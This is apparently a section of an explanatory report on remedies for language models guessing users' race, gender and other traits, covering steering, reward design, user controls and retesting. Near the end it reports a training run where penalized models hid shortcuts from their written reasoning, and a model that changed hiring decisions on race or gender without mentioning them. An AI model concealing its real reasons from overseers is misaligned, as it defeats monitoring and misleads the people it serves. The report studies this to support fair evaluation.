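Steering can also replace a model's wrong guess about a user with what the user said. In their 2025 study of stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated users who stated their identity and then, over six more rounds, mentioned interests associated with a different group. In up to 38.6% of these conversations, probes indicated that Llama represented the user as the wrong gender. In Gemma, stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests outweighed the user's stated race.

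The researchers then added a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. After six rounds, the models rated the stated group most likely in more than 77% of conversations. For many groups, they did so in every conversation. When the multiple was too large, the models gave malformed answers that contained only the group's name.

This remedy makes the correct identity more prominent, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. It suits users who want their identity taken into account, but not those who stated it once and would prefer that the assistant leave it out of later answers.

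For users who had not stated their identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards a "no information" class. When then asked for something like a story about the user, the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often than they did without steering, possibly because the probe was trained on short greetings as its examples of "no information". The steering direction may therefore represent a greeting better than it represents an unknown identity.

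### Changing the reward

Prompts and activation edits leave the training incentive in place. A developer can weaken it by training the assistant to ask users for their preferences, because once a user states a preference, knowing the trait often doesn't improve the prediction. The drawback is that users have to answer an extra question. To check that the assistant asks consistently, the developer can compare how often it asks users with and without strong demographic cues. If it stops asking when a user seems to be a woman, it is probably guessing her preference from her gender.

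When training scores a written profile, the developer decides which fields to score. Removing age, gender and marital status from the profile that Zhao and colleagues scored would end the direct reward for guessing them. *EXACT* (2026), a method for adapting answers to individual users, describes preferences with attributes such as "formal", "concise" and "vivid". But its list also includes "hedonist" and "collectivist", which come close to describing a person's beliefs, so a developer has to review every field.

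The scoring can also discourage weak guesses. Suppose a correct entry earns 1 point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong entry loses c points. A guess with probability p of being right pays only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

With c set to 9, the model should leave a field blank unless it is more than 90% sure. Guessing from an emoji with 53% confidence would lose 3.7 points on average. A confident guess from a clearer cue would still gain points on average, so developers would still need to decide which fields to score.

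#### Penalizing dependence on the trait

Demir, Shen and colleagues found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the quality gaps between demographic groups. The reward model may contribute to this, because it scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. The usual training method can't correct the problem because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

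The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled whether the difference should affect the answer. For pairs in which it shouldn't, one version of their method penalizes the gap between μ and μ′, the average rewards for the answers to the two prompts:

L = ½(μ − μ′)²

If answers to the prompt about a woman average 6.0 and answers to the prompt about a man average 6.4, the penalty is 0.08. But the reward model might score everything higher when the prompt mentions a man. Another version therefore rewrites the answers about the man to refer to a woman, and scores both sets under the prompt about the woman. If both sets now average 6.0, the answers were equally good. The method repeats the comparison under the prompt about the man and penalizes any remaining gaps.

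Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences while preserving overall quality, and that the models still adapted where the trait was relevant. But equal rewards don't guarantee equal advice, since a model could suggest nursing to women and engineering to men and earn 6.0 for both answers. Evaluators should therefore compare the content of the answers. They should also test indirect cues such as dialect and hobbies, because the training pairs state race or gender in the prompt.

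#### Penalizing only what the model writes

A developer might instead penalize phrases such as "as a woman, you might enjoy…". These are easy to penalize because a judge can find them in the text, but the judge can't see an unstated guess that changed which book the assistant named. The scoring guide in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts points for forced or irrelevant personal details and for leaving out personal information that should have been used. That should make answers less awkward, but it doesn't discourage unstated guesses that improve them.

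Evidence from a different problem suggests that such a penalty can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

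If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

The same could happen with personal traits. If guessing a user's religion still raises the score and only mentioning it lowers it, the model scores best by guessing and saying nothing. The run concerned shortcuts, so it can't show how strong this effect would be for traits. But models already leave traits out of their explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when the demographic signal changed, and the model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. A drop in mentions therefore doesn't show that a remedy worked. The developer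 has to test whether the answers still change with the cue.

### Giving users control

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether and how the inference affects the answers. A written profile makes this practical because users can read and correct it. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that offers similar control over activations.

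Correcting a profile doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the correction, since stereotyped interests can outweigh even a plain statement of identity. The developer can test this by changing a field, starting a new conversation full of contrary cues, and checking which version the answers reflect. The developer can also check whether a deleted entry comes back after more conversations. Users also need a way to leave a field permanently blank. Otherwise, they may have to disclose their actual religion to remove a wrong guess about it.

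Limiting a system's memory reduces the evidence it has for guessing a trait. In the earlier example of ten weak cues, a system that chose the likelier group was right about 73% of the time. If its memory kept only three of those cues, it would be right about 65% of the time. Such a limit exposes fewer people's traits, but a system that keeps guessing will misread more people, and users have to repeat facts they wanted it to remember.

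An assistant could also personalize its answers using only what users have stated. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalization affects people over time, gave models summaries of past conversations or descriptions based on surveys, and told them not to speculate further about the participants. It therefore does not measure how inferred traits affect users. The models may still have made some unstated guesses, since instructions to ignore race and gender work poorly.

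### Keeping adaptation that users need

Any of these remedies can remove something useful. Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing their age direction could remove films suitable for a child along with the stereotypes, and they treat the edit as a way to study causes rather than a fix ready for a product. An edit may also affect users who state a trait themselves, because the same direction can represent both a guess about the trait and a statement such as "I'm pregnant".

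MMLU doesn't measure this loss. The developer needs some matched pairs for which the right answer depends on the trait, such as the same question about painkillers from a pregnant user and from one who isn't pregnant. Suppose 95% of pregnant users received the correct warning before an edit and 80% receive it afterwards. A smaller gender gap in salary advice would not justify using that edit on medical questions. The developer could limit the edit to salary advice or look for another remedy.

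### Retesting with new cues and methods

Before building a fix, the developer should reserve some cues and at least one method for testing it. Tests of the model's internal representations are worth including even if its answers look fair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that race and gender could change a model's internal representation of the user's expertise while barely changing the measured property of its output. A different prompt might make such a difference affect the answers, as the company details did in the hiring study.

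For a fix that removes a gender direction found from names, the tests could run in this order:

1. Repeat the original matched-pair test with names. If the gap remains, the fix has failed and the later tests can wait.
2. Use cues that played no part in the fix, such as hobbies, family roles and writing style, inside the full prompt of the product. If the gap returns, the fix has only changed how the model responds to names.
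3. Test requests for which gender should matter, along with unrelated tasks, to find out what the fix has damaged.
4. Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited model, using the new cues and a text-only baseline. The old probe is no use here, because the edit removed the direction it reads.
5. If a new probe finds gender, change what it reads during generation and check whether the answers change. If they don't, record gender as encoded but not shown to be used.
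6. Repeat the tests after any update to the model, the prompt or the memory system.

An outside auditor who can't see activations has to skip the fourth and fifth steps. The second step needs the most data, because a retest with a few hundred answers can show that a fix removed most of a large gap, but not whether a small one remains.
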